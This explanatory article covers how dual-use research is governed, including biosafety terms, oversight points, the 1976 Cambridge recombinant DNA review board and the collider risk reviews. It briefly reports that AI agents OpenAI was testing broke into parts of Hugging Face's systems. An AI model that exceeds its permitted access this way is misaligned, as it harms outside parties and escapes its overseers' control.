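# Dual-use research oversight and the role of non-specialists in governing scientific risk

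## What dual-use research is and where it can be overseen

Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results, methods or products could also cause serious harm. For example, a laboratory that can assemble a virus from synthetic DNA can study a disease that no longer circulates, but someone with worse motives could use the same method to bring the disease back. Most of the cases that worry governments come from two fields, the engineering of pathogens (microbes and viruses that cause disease) and the building of advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists, funding agencies, journals, companies, legislatures and courts all have some say over such work, and sometimes non-specialists do too. A non-specialist is anyone who takes part in a decision about research without expertise in the field that produces the risk, such as a city resident, a judge, or a physicist ruling on virus research.

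### The main terms

The label "dual-use research of concern", or DURC, is narrower and comes from the life sciences. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), applies it to peaceful research that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. The American government adopted the label in 2012 for the life-science research it singled out for extra review. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the American Congress, gives the example of work that makes the Ebola virus more harmful.

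Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Few people object to some of it, such as altering a bacterium to digest spilled oil. Only a small part of the field makes a pathogen more dangerous. The best-known example is a pair of studies from 2012 in which researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes how "gain of function" has since become a catch-all term that confuses the public, because virologists also use it for routine laboratory techniques.

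Deciding which research counts as dangerous is a matter of judgement. GAO's worrying cases included a project on self-spreading vaccines meant to rid African wildlife of Ebola. GAO included it because the experiments increased the infectivity of a pathogen that can infect humans, although they did not make Ebola more likely to jump from animals to people. The current official category, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, dates from July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for such work.

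Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release, and biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse or deliberate release. It is a biosafety failure if a technician pricks her finger on a contaminated needle, and a biosecurity failure if she takes a vial home to sell. American laboratories sort their precautions into four biosafety levels, each of which adds to the precautions of the level below.

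| Level | What the laboratory handles | Typical precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Open benches, standard practice | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate hazard that cause human disease | Restricted access; cabinets for any work that may splash or form a mist | *Salmonella* |
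| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Special engineering and building design | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| BSL-4 | Agents that often kill and for which no vaccine or treatment exists, or whose risk is unknown | Tightly controlled entry, specific and thorough training | Viruses related to Ebola |

These levels come from a federal manual that is only advisory. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the institution picks the level for each project in consultation with the scientist who leads it.

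An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information becomes known. In 2001 researchers created a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines and existing immunity. GAO reports that this raised fears that terrorists might apply the same technique to smallpox. Locking up samples does not protect against a method that has already been published. Information hazards also complicate public oversight. The Congressional Research Service points out that publishing agencies' reviews of risky projects would let citizens see why officials approved them, but could also disclose dangerous methods.

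Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no agreed exact definition. Some definitions compare a model with its rivals. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. Governments have often preferred to use the amount of computing power that went into training, because they can write that number into a rule. This measure is becoming less useful, since developers now get large gains from later rounds of training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The choice of definition matters because it determines which companies face any checks at all.

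### Why these risks raise a question of authority

People who might catch an escaped virus have no chance to decline the risk, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who can read the consent form and leave. The Congressional Research Service describes the public in this debate as everyone who could fall ill or die from a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The same people would benefit if the research led to a vaccine, so refusing to allow it also affects people whom nobody consulted.

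A single laboratory can cause the harm, so each laboratory's judgement of its own risk is a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's work in one laboratory carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a pandemic virus. The scientists there might reasonably find that tolerable. But if 100 such laboratories work for ten years, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5 per cent.

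AI companies face a related problem, which competition makes worse. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that each company can slow only its own work, so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise. This can harm outsiders. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company.

Some of these harms are also irreversible. Nobody can recall a virus that is spreading between cities, or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such decisions exists only if someone can prevent or constrain the act before its effects become irreversible. Control therefore depends largely on how early in a project outsiders can object.

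### Where someone can check the work

Funding usually offers the earliest chance for oversight. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, fellow scientists judge a proposal's merit and flag biological hazards. Staff then go through a safety checklist, and agency officials make the decision. Legislators and presidents can also withdraw money from a whole class of research. But a funder that refuses a proposal withholds only its own money. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Frontier AI depends still more on private capital, and according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, investors can factor risk into the price of an investment but more often reward speed.

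Next, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have recombined or made in the laboratory. An institution that takes NIH money must apply the NIH's safety guidelines to all such work, even projects the NIH does not fund. The reviewers are mostly the researcher's colleagues, advised by a professional biosafety officer. It helps that they know the building and the people, but they also have to keep working with those people. Gillum and colleagues cite earlier research that found that scientists with high standing in their institutions often resist safety requirements.

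AI companies have internal reviews too, and executives control them. Under Amazon's published framework, if a model crosses a danger threshold, the testing team reports it to the head of model development, the chief security officer and a lawyer. Senior leadership then makes the "go/no-go" decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no clear mention in the framework of anyone whose job is to challenge management.

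A government can also control access to the materials and equipment that research needs. American law requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register. In 2023 the register listed 8,599 people and 226 organisations. Officials at the health and agriculture departments draw up the lists of agents, and the rules can cover private laboratories that no funding agency supervises. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Legislators or regulators set the amount of computing power at which duties begin. Researchers have also proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their large customers, much as banks do. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists work on such schemes, their legal difficulties and the limits of controlling chokepoints.

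Publication is a late point to intervene because the experiment is already over and oversight can only limit the spread of the knowledge. Journal editors decide whether to publish, usually with advice from other scientists. Many editors voluntarily screen manuscripts for dual-use risk, but according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), they do so inconsistently, and no international standard exists for weighing the risks against the benefits.

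For AI, the corresponding moment is release, and the developer decides. A company can open a model to everyone at once, admit users gradually, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the question of how developers could apply comparable standards of acceptable risk as unsolved. At most laboratories, an outside evaluator who disagrees with a release can only warn or publish. Checking a model at release can also be too late, because the model may cause trouble during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

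General law applies to research regardless of who funds it. Legislators can ban an experiment, license a laboratory or make a company liable for damage, and judges interpret those rules when someone brings a case. However, statutes take time to pass and apply only within a country's borders. The Congressional Research Service warns that a strict domestic ban could push researchers towards countries with looser rules. It also notes that the wording matters, because a broad definition of gain-of-function research would cover harmless work and researchers could avoid a narrow one.

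### Questions of fact and questions of value

Each of these decisions involves both questions of fact and value judgments. How likely an escape is, how many people it would kill, and whether the experiment would yield a vaccine are questions of fact, even when nobody knows the answers. What level of risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should bear it are value judgments that no measurement can settle. WHO defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. Probability and severity are both factual matters, but people who agree on them may still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

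People debate dual-use research with more confidence than the evidence supports. No single body collects reports of American laboratory accidents, so estimates of escape rates rest on scattered records. The eight experts GAO interviewed split four to four on whether gain-of-function research of concern had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. One held that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt"; none of the others went that far. Eight interviews cannot represent a profession, but they show that consulting experts may not settle a factual question.

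People also disagree about values. Some ethicists would allow the riskiest experiments only where no safer method could bring the same public health benefit. Someone who gives more weight to the next natural pandemic might accept a dangerous experiment for a small chance of a better vaccine. Assessors also make value judgments before they start calculating, when they choose which harms to count and how much to trust each piece of data. According to the Congressional Research Service, a small group of experts may be better at assessing a fixed set of factors, but wider public input may make the choice of those factors more legitimate. Political theorists have long argued over how to balance the two.

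A virologist who wants to find out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread among mammals can predict the likely effect of each mutation better than almost anyone. But the chance that a glove tears or a ventilation system fails depends on human error and engineering, and the evidence for it is in accident records. People who study hostile groups are better placed to judge whether one could repeat her work from the published paper. Her knowledge of the virus also gives her no special standing to decide whether it would be fair for the laboratory's neighbours to carry most of the early risk while patients in other countries receive the vaccine. The body that is to review the riskiest American proposals under the 2026 policy will draw on expertise in law enforcement, cybersecurity and ethics as well as microbiology.

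AI developers are in a similar position. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that the company that builds a model knows it best, but argues that the company lacks the full context of each use, such as in a hospital or a bank.

### The people who decide

Scientists working in the field know the research best and often have a stake in its going ahead. They choose which experiments to propose, and they dominate peer review and biosafety committees. A scientist from another field, such as a chemist on a panel about viruses, understands evidence and laboratories in general but is a non-specialist on the risk itself.

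Experts in risk and safety, such as biosafety officers, security analysts and the evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities, study how things go wrong. They tend to advise or administer, while others write the rules. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in Nevada to discuss a new federal policy on dangerous pathogens. Participants supported the policy's aims but said its undefined terms left them unsure how to apply it.

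Officials and elected politicians control public budgets, licences and statutes. Some officials are scientists by training, but most legislators are not, and they rely on staff, hearings and whoever gets a meeting with them. Voters can remove politicians, but not journal editors or laboratory heads. Company executives and trustees are harder to place in this group. They may have as much practical power over an AI model as a minister does, but they are accountable to owners or bound by a founding charter.

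Judges get involved only when somebody sues or prosecutes. They hear evidence from rival experts, apply a legal test, and can halt a project. The test may have little to do with how dangerous the project is. For example, a court can resolve a case by finding that an agency skipped a required step or that the person who sued had no right to do so.

Ordinary citizens can sit as lay members of a review body, in places reserved for the public, or join a citizens' jury or assembly, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Their power is usually advisory, and they often have little information. For example, GAO found that the American health department reports to other federal bodies on its riskier pathogen projects and the steps taken to make them safer, but does not routinely share those reports with the public.

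## Cambridge, 1976: residents rule on recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic experiments at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and asked a board of residents whether to allow them. The experiments used recombinant DNA, a technique then about four years old. The scientists who invented it had already paused part of the work and written safety rules for resuming it, and the residents had to judge whether those rules were good enough for their city.

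### The scientists' pause and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 researchers in California discovered that a certain enzyme cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A scientist can use the enzyme to join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that passes easily between bacteria, and then insert the plasmid into a bacterium. When the bacterium multiplies, it copies the toad gene too.

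Recombinant DNA experiments usually used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes into *E. coli* from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* known as K-12, which scientists generally believed could no longer live outside the laboratory. But microbiologists feared that an altered K-12 might meet the *E. coli* in someone's intestines and create a new hazard there (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

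In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins to bacteria that had neither. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Fredrickson (1991) gives a detailed history of that meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, but he was not a detached observer, since he became director of NIH in 1975 and had to defend the rules that resulted from the meeting.

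About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg settled the invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended, and a few lawyers spoke about liability and regulation. On the last morning the scientists agreed on a statement that work should resume with safeguards that matched the estimated hazard of each experiment, and that some experiments should still wait. Four or five people voted against it. The safeguards were physical containment, such as sealed rooms and controlled air flow, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped. The next day NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the statement as interim rules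 for laboratories with federal money.

The scientists at Asilomar were experts in genes, but many of them knew little about infection and were non-specialists on that part of the risk. Peterson quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who recalled that most early users of the technique had very little training in microbiology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. During the conference, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked one expert panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. The panel members admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had probably all had too little experience.

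Critics objected more to the agenda. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the meeting's purpose was to review progress and discuss how to deal with the potential biohazards. That left out deliberate misuse, the genetic alteration of people, and whether anyone outside the field should help decide if the work went ahead. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter to the conference that "decisions at this crossroad of biological research must not be made without public participation". Organisers handed out copies, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

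Defenders can reply that the conference had a limited job and did it. Fredrickson argues that critics should judge it by what people knew in 1975. The scientists had stopped their own experiments when no law required it, and the restrictions they accepted stayed largely in place until the end of 1978. Peterson adds that many reform-minded scientists wanted open public discussion but thought that researchers should take the lead on policy, because only they could tell whether the likely risks outweighed the benefits. These points fairly answer the charge that the scientists neglected safety, but they do less to answer the complaint from Science for the People, because weighing risks against benefits is partly a value judgment. The lawyers at Asilomar had also warned that the public, which paid for the research, would insist on a say. By Fredrickson's account, the warning mainly made the scientists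 more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

### Harvard's laboratory and the council hearings

In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that graded physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4, the most strict. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, with controlled access and air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards. The university announced a public meeting about the laboratory in the classified pages of a local newspaper, according to Scheffler (2025) in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history based on company papers and city records. The notice mentioned renovating rooms for research on cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids, but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

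The opposition began among Harvard's biologists, several of whom thought the building was unsafe. They invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal debate. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". In it, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee dismissed the focus on Cambridge residents, saying that an escaped organism would be a problem for the whole world. The city manager saw no need for the city to get involved.

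The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disagreed. He knew little about molecular biology, but he had built his career partly on fights with Harvard, and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to make a car park. His supporters lived mostly in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long complained that others decided where to put hazardous workplaces without considering residents' health. At the hearings he asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and he pressed the scientists about what they poured into the sewers. Scheffler argues that scientists had treated recombinant DNA as a danger to laboratory workers or to humanity in general, and that Vellucci's questions made it a matter of public health in one city. Massachusetts cities already had wide legal powers over public health.

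The council held two hearings, on 23 June and 7 July, before overflowing crowds. At the second it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and a review board. Scheffler describes the moratorium as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), published that autumn, reports that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The group complained that less strictly contained work was continuing at both universities. Its version is more likely, since it was writing at the time and wanted a wider ban. The group also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides at both hearings.

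### Who sat on the board

The city manager, James L. Sullivan, chose residents from different occupations and neighbourhoods for the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and explained why in the City of Cambridge's letter of 6 August 1976 to its council. Some people had advised him to combine supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens. He rejected this because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of biologists and geneticists because the subject was so complex. He rejected this too, because the matter had reached the city through scientists' disagreement about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them.

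| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Dr Francis Comunale (chair) | City commissioner of health and hospitals |
| Daniel J. Hayes (vice-chair) | Businessman, former mayor and councillor |
| Dr John L. Brusch | Physician certified in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee |
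| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee and of a family charity's board |
| William J. LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Sociologist at Tufts University |

The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* reported that Sullivan had chosen "laymen". None of the nine did genetic research, but several had relevant experience. Brusch specialised in infectious disease and knew more about that part of the risk than many of the scientists at Asilomar. Four or five others had worked in health care or overseen it. LeMessurier knew about buildings, which was useful for a question about containment. Krimsky was already familiar with the dispute; Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People. The board was closer to a panel of experienced local citizens than to a modern citizens' jury, which organisers usually recruit by random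 selection.

The review board's task was to find out whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It had considerable powers for an advisory body. It could hire scientific consultants if the city manager approved, ask for reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and MIT, obtain laboratory plans, and answer residents' questions. It advised the health commissioner but could not forbid anything, and the city council made the decision.

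### The verdict and the ordinance

The board was supposed to report in two months but took more than four, while the council extended the moratorium by another three months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, a later retrospective, reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. Scheffler describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe. Outside the hearings, researchers ran street stalls and brought city representatives into their laboratories.

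The members decided unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. In their report, dated 21 December 1976, they objected to leaving such decisions to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They also claimed an advantage as outsiders, saying that worry about the universities losing grants or good researchers had never influenced their discussion. Because the city had asked about public health, the board put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit. Its scope was therefore much like that of Asilomar, which critics had accused of looking only at laboratory safety.

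Scientists on both sides praised the result. In *DNA, Eventually*, a Harvard Crimson report from January 1977, Dalton quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, as saying that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, had one reservation. The board wanted every P3 experiment to use at least "EK2" biological containment, meaning a weakened *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Meselson thought this was strict enough for P4 work. Hayes, by then the board's chair, answered that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule was an easy precaution against this. The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study. Its members had read other reviews closely enough to choose a measure from one of them and defend it to a leading biochemist.

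On 7 February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the research. Ackermann supported the law partly because she doubted that a ban would work. If scientists could not use their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

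The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money. It added these rules:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its biohazards committee had to include laboratory technicians and at least one community representative with no tie to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve.
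- P3 experiments had to use EK2 containment or better, and the city banned anything that NIH classed as more hazardous than that.
- Researchers had to check the purity of their bacteria and test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect escaped organisms in their workers, including in the gut, and report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner.
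- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals and inspect laboratories. Violations could bring fines of $200 a day and closure.

Scheffler quotes a letter from David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and Nobel laureate, who complained that Cambridge's rules prohibited research he wanted to do that was legal under the NIH rules. The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, admitted that he knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions, but he was not very sympathetic. He thought that if no organism safe enough for an experiment existed, the rule would encourage someone to create one.

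With hindsight, the extra safeguards probably prevented little harm. Fredrickson reports that by 1977 scientists no longer saw a serious hazard in the main fear, that K-12 could turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. He adds that none of the harms debated at Asilomar had appeared fifteen years later. The board could not have known this in 1976, and it did let the research proceed. Its verdict is evidence that a mostly non-specialist group can learn a technical subject well enough to reach a decision that specialists respect. It is weaker evidence about how such groups handle deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was working with recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that almost all the debate had concerned accidental release and that people had completely ignored bioterrorism.

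### Did the rules help to build an industry?

Cambridge now has one of the densest concentrations of biotechnology companies in the world, and local people often credit the events of 1976. An anniversary article in Cambridge Day states that the hearings led to the boom. Two witnesses agreed in June 2026 interviews with GBH News, a Boston public broadcaster. David Clem, a city councillor in 1976, said Cambridge became the place to go because it had settled its rules. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who helped found the company Biogen, said the rules had removed a lot of uncertainty. Both have first-hand knowledge of the history, but both also profited from the boom, Clem as a property developer and Sharp through Biogen. Feldman and Lowe's scholarly study, *Consensus from Controversy* (2008), also argues that the restrictive ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment and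 anchored the industry.

The best evidence comes from company papers in Scheffler's history. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, an investor warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit its work and suggested neighbouring cities instead. But Biogen's vice-president for finance found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden were already raising concerns. He concluded that Cambridge was preferable because the dispute there was over, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities". A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, also met opposition outside Cambridge. It tried Somerville, where about 200 residents came to a meeting and the city refused a permit. It then opened in Boston after a long fight with a working-class neighbourhood, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

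Biogen helped to restore the rules and shape them to suit industry. In 1978 the city had accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another, and by 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. Biogen's letter of inquiry brought the repeal to light, and the company then negotiated a new version that covered manufacturing as well as research. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a full public review every year, which could have closed an expensive plant at any time. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the revised law passed 8–1 in 1981, with Vellucci against.

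Banks had their own reasons to like the system. Investors would pay for scientists but not buildings, so companies needed construction loans, and lenders worried that public opposition might stop a half-built laboratory. Scheffler found that lenders and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had gone through the city's approval process. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) quotes his observation that calls for local rules came first from left-wing activists and populist mayors, and later from the state's biotechnology trade association and property developers. By 2024, about 90 communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. The trade association encouraged communities to copy Cambridge and gave its top rating most readily to those that did.

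But there are other good explanations for the industry's growth in Cambridge, and the most important is the universities. Biogen's American scientific advisers regarded being close to Harvard or MIT as essential, which in practice meant Cambridge. The founders of the Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. The city also had a large empty site in East Cambridge, which it had cleared in the 1960s for a NASA headquarters that never came. After a 1980 state law limited taxes on homes, the city badly needed business tax revenue. According to the Genetics Institute's chief executive, even Vellucci told the company in private that he wanted it in Cambridge, though he would "roast" it at the public hearing.

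California's experience counts against the strongest version of the claim, that a city needed strict rules to attract biotechnology. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared that other communities would demand regulation, and another early company, Cetus, put its laboratories outside Berkeley for a similar reason. The industry flourished there, and in 1982 the *New York Times* attributed its early growth partly to looser rules. The records support a more modest claim, that companies that already wanted to be near Harvard and MIT preferred a city with settled rules to neighbours that might still ban them. That preference might explain why they chose Cambridge over Somerville, but it cannot show that the Boston area would have had a smaller industry without the ordinance. It also undermines the common prediction that local control would drive the research away.

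Public concern continued after the industry arrived. At the hearings on Biogen in 1980, a former member of the review board, who introduced herself as "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that she and her neighbours were very frightened of the new factory. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from nearby sewers in response. Later in the decade the highest court in Massachusetts strengthened the city's position in a case about toxic chemicals. It ruled that federal law did not override stricter local health rules, and that a town's health officials had the final authority to weigh the risks of such research to its inhabitants.

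### Outsiders on later committees

Outsiders gained a permanent place in federal oversight more slowly. The RAC, which wrote the NIH guidelines, was at first made up mainly of biomedical researchers. In 1978 the federal health department enlarged it and added members from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Most of these public members were professionals, so the committee was never much like the Cambridge board. As fears about bacteria faded, the RAC turned increasingly to experiments that put altered genes into patients. In 2019 NIH ended the RAC's review of individual gene-therapy trials and replaced the RAC with a committee that gives broader advice on new biotechnologies.

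The role of community member on an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) descends more directly from the Cambridge experiment. NIH guidelines require each IBC to have at least two members who have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The institution normally chooses these members, but Cambridge gives residents a stronger position. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, requires the Health Policy Board to approve at least one community representative on every IBC and requires each IBC to send its minutes to the city. A separate city committee approves one-year permits and can inspect laboratories. The law also bans work at the highest containment level.

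A community member on an IBC has much less power than the board of 1976 had. The board worked for the city, could call for evidence and hire its own advisers, and spent months debating one large question. An IBC's community member helps the institution's own scientists review one project after another. Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) claims that public members create good will and credibility over time, and that residents feel protected. It notes that recent disputes about laboratories in Cambridge have been about nuisance and housing, while those in outlying towns have been about fear of the research. But the department runs the system it is describing, and decades of mostly low-hazard work could also explain why people are calm. Community members could also create good will without influencing any decisions.

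It may become easier to find out how much these community members do, because in 2025 NIH began requiring institutions to post the minutes of their IBC meetings online. Later that year it began consulting on a wider reform of its biosafety rules, which are still based on the 1976 guidelines. The policy of July 2026 sends the riskiest pathogen proposals to a separate new review body, so community members still mostly review routine projects of the kind Cambridge residents stopped fighting over long ago.

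## Particle colliders: judges and the risk of a global disaster

Between 1999 and 2010, a few people asked American and European courts to stop two particle colliders because they feared the machines might destroy the Earth. A collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the fragments. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides heavy nuclei such as gold. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which belongs to the European particle physics organisation CERN, occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva and reaches much higher energies. The laboratories had physicists review the risk, and no judge evaluated the physics in those reviews.

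### The feared disasters and the cosmic-ray argument

The first fear was that a collision might produce a strangelet, a small lump of "strange matter". Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, and theorists have speculated that strange matter, which contains a third kind, might be more stable. If the strangelet were negatively charged, it might attract nearby nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

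The second fear was that a collision would create a microscopic black hole. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. Critics asked what would happen if the theory was wrong and the black hole settled inside the Earth and grew.

The third was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

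The main reply to all three is that similar collisions happen naturally without causing a disaster. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with more energy than any collider can supply. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. Since none of the natural collisions set off vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 in 10^36.

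The argument is weaker for strangelets and black holes. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving fast and may break up or pass straight through. Two beams colliding head-on can leave debris almost at rest, which gives it more time to do damage. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) addressed this in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars astronomers see limits how often this can happen. For black holes, physicists later pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that dangerous black holes would have destroyed them long ago.

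### The physicists' reviews

Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss and Wilczek, who came from universities and research institutes rather than Brookhaven, wrote the official report on RHIC in 1999. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek had accidentally helped start the public alarm when his comment that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" prompted a surge of media calls. The four concluded that well-established physics ruled out all three disasters and that Brookhaven had no reason to delay.

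De Rujula led a separate panel for CERN. CERN might have gained from a delay at its American competitor, which makes the panel's favourable verdict more credible. However, CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion experiment. Dar and colleagues acknowledged that their safety margin for that experiment was about 53,000 times smaller than for RHIC, and advised further work.

A CERN study group found in 2003 that the LHC presented no danger, and *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) confirmed this with newer evidence. All five authors gave CERN's theory division as their address, though one also listed a permanent post in Moscow.

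These reviewers were experts on quarks and gravity but non-specialists on how much risk the public should bear. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, objected that physicists and administrators had chosen the safety criteria for RHIC without risk professionals or representatives of the public.

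### Kent's criticism of the risk bounds

Dar and colleagues had calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get at most 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report gave a bound of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero, but he argued that the limits alone should not reassure anybody.

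The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The phrase was withdrawn after Kent objected. In a 2015 note, he guessed how the error had arisen. On the report's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

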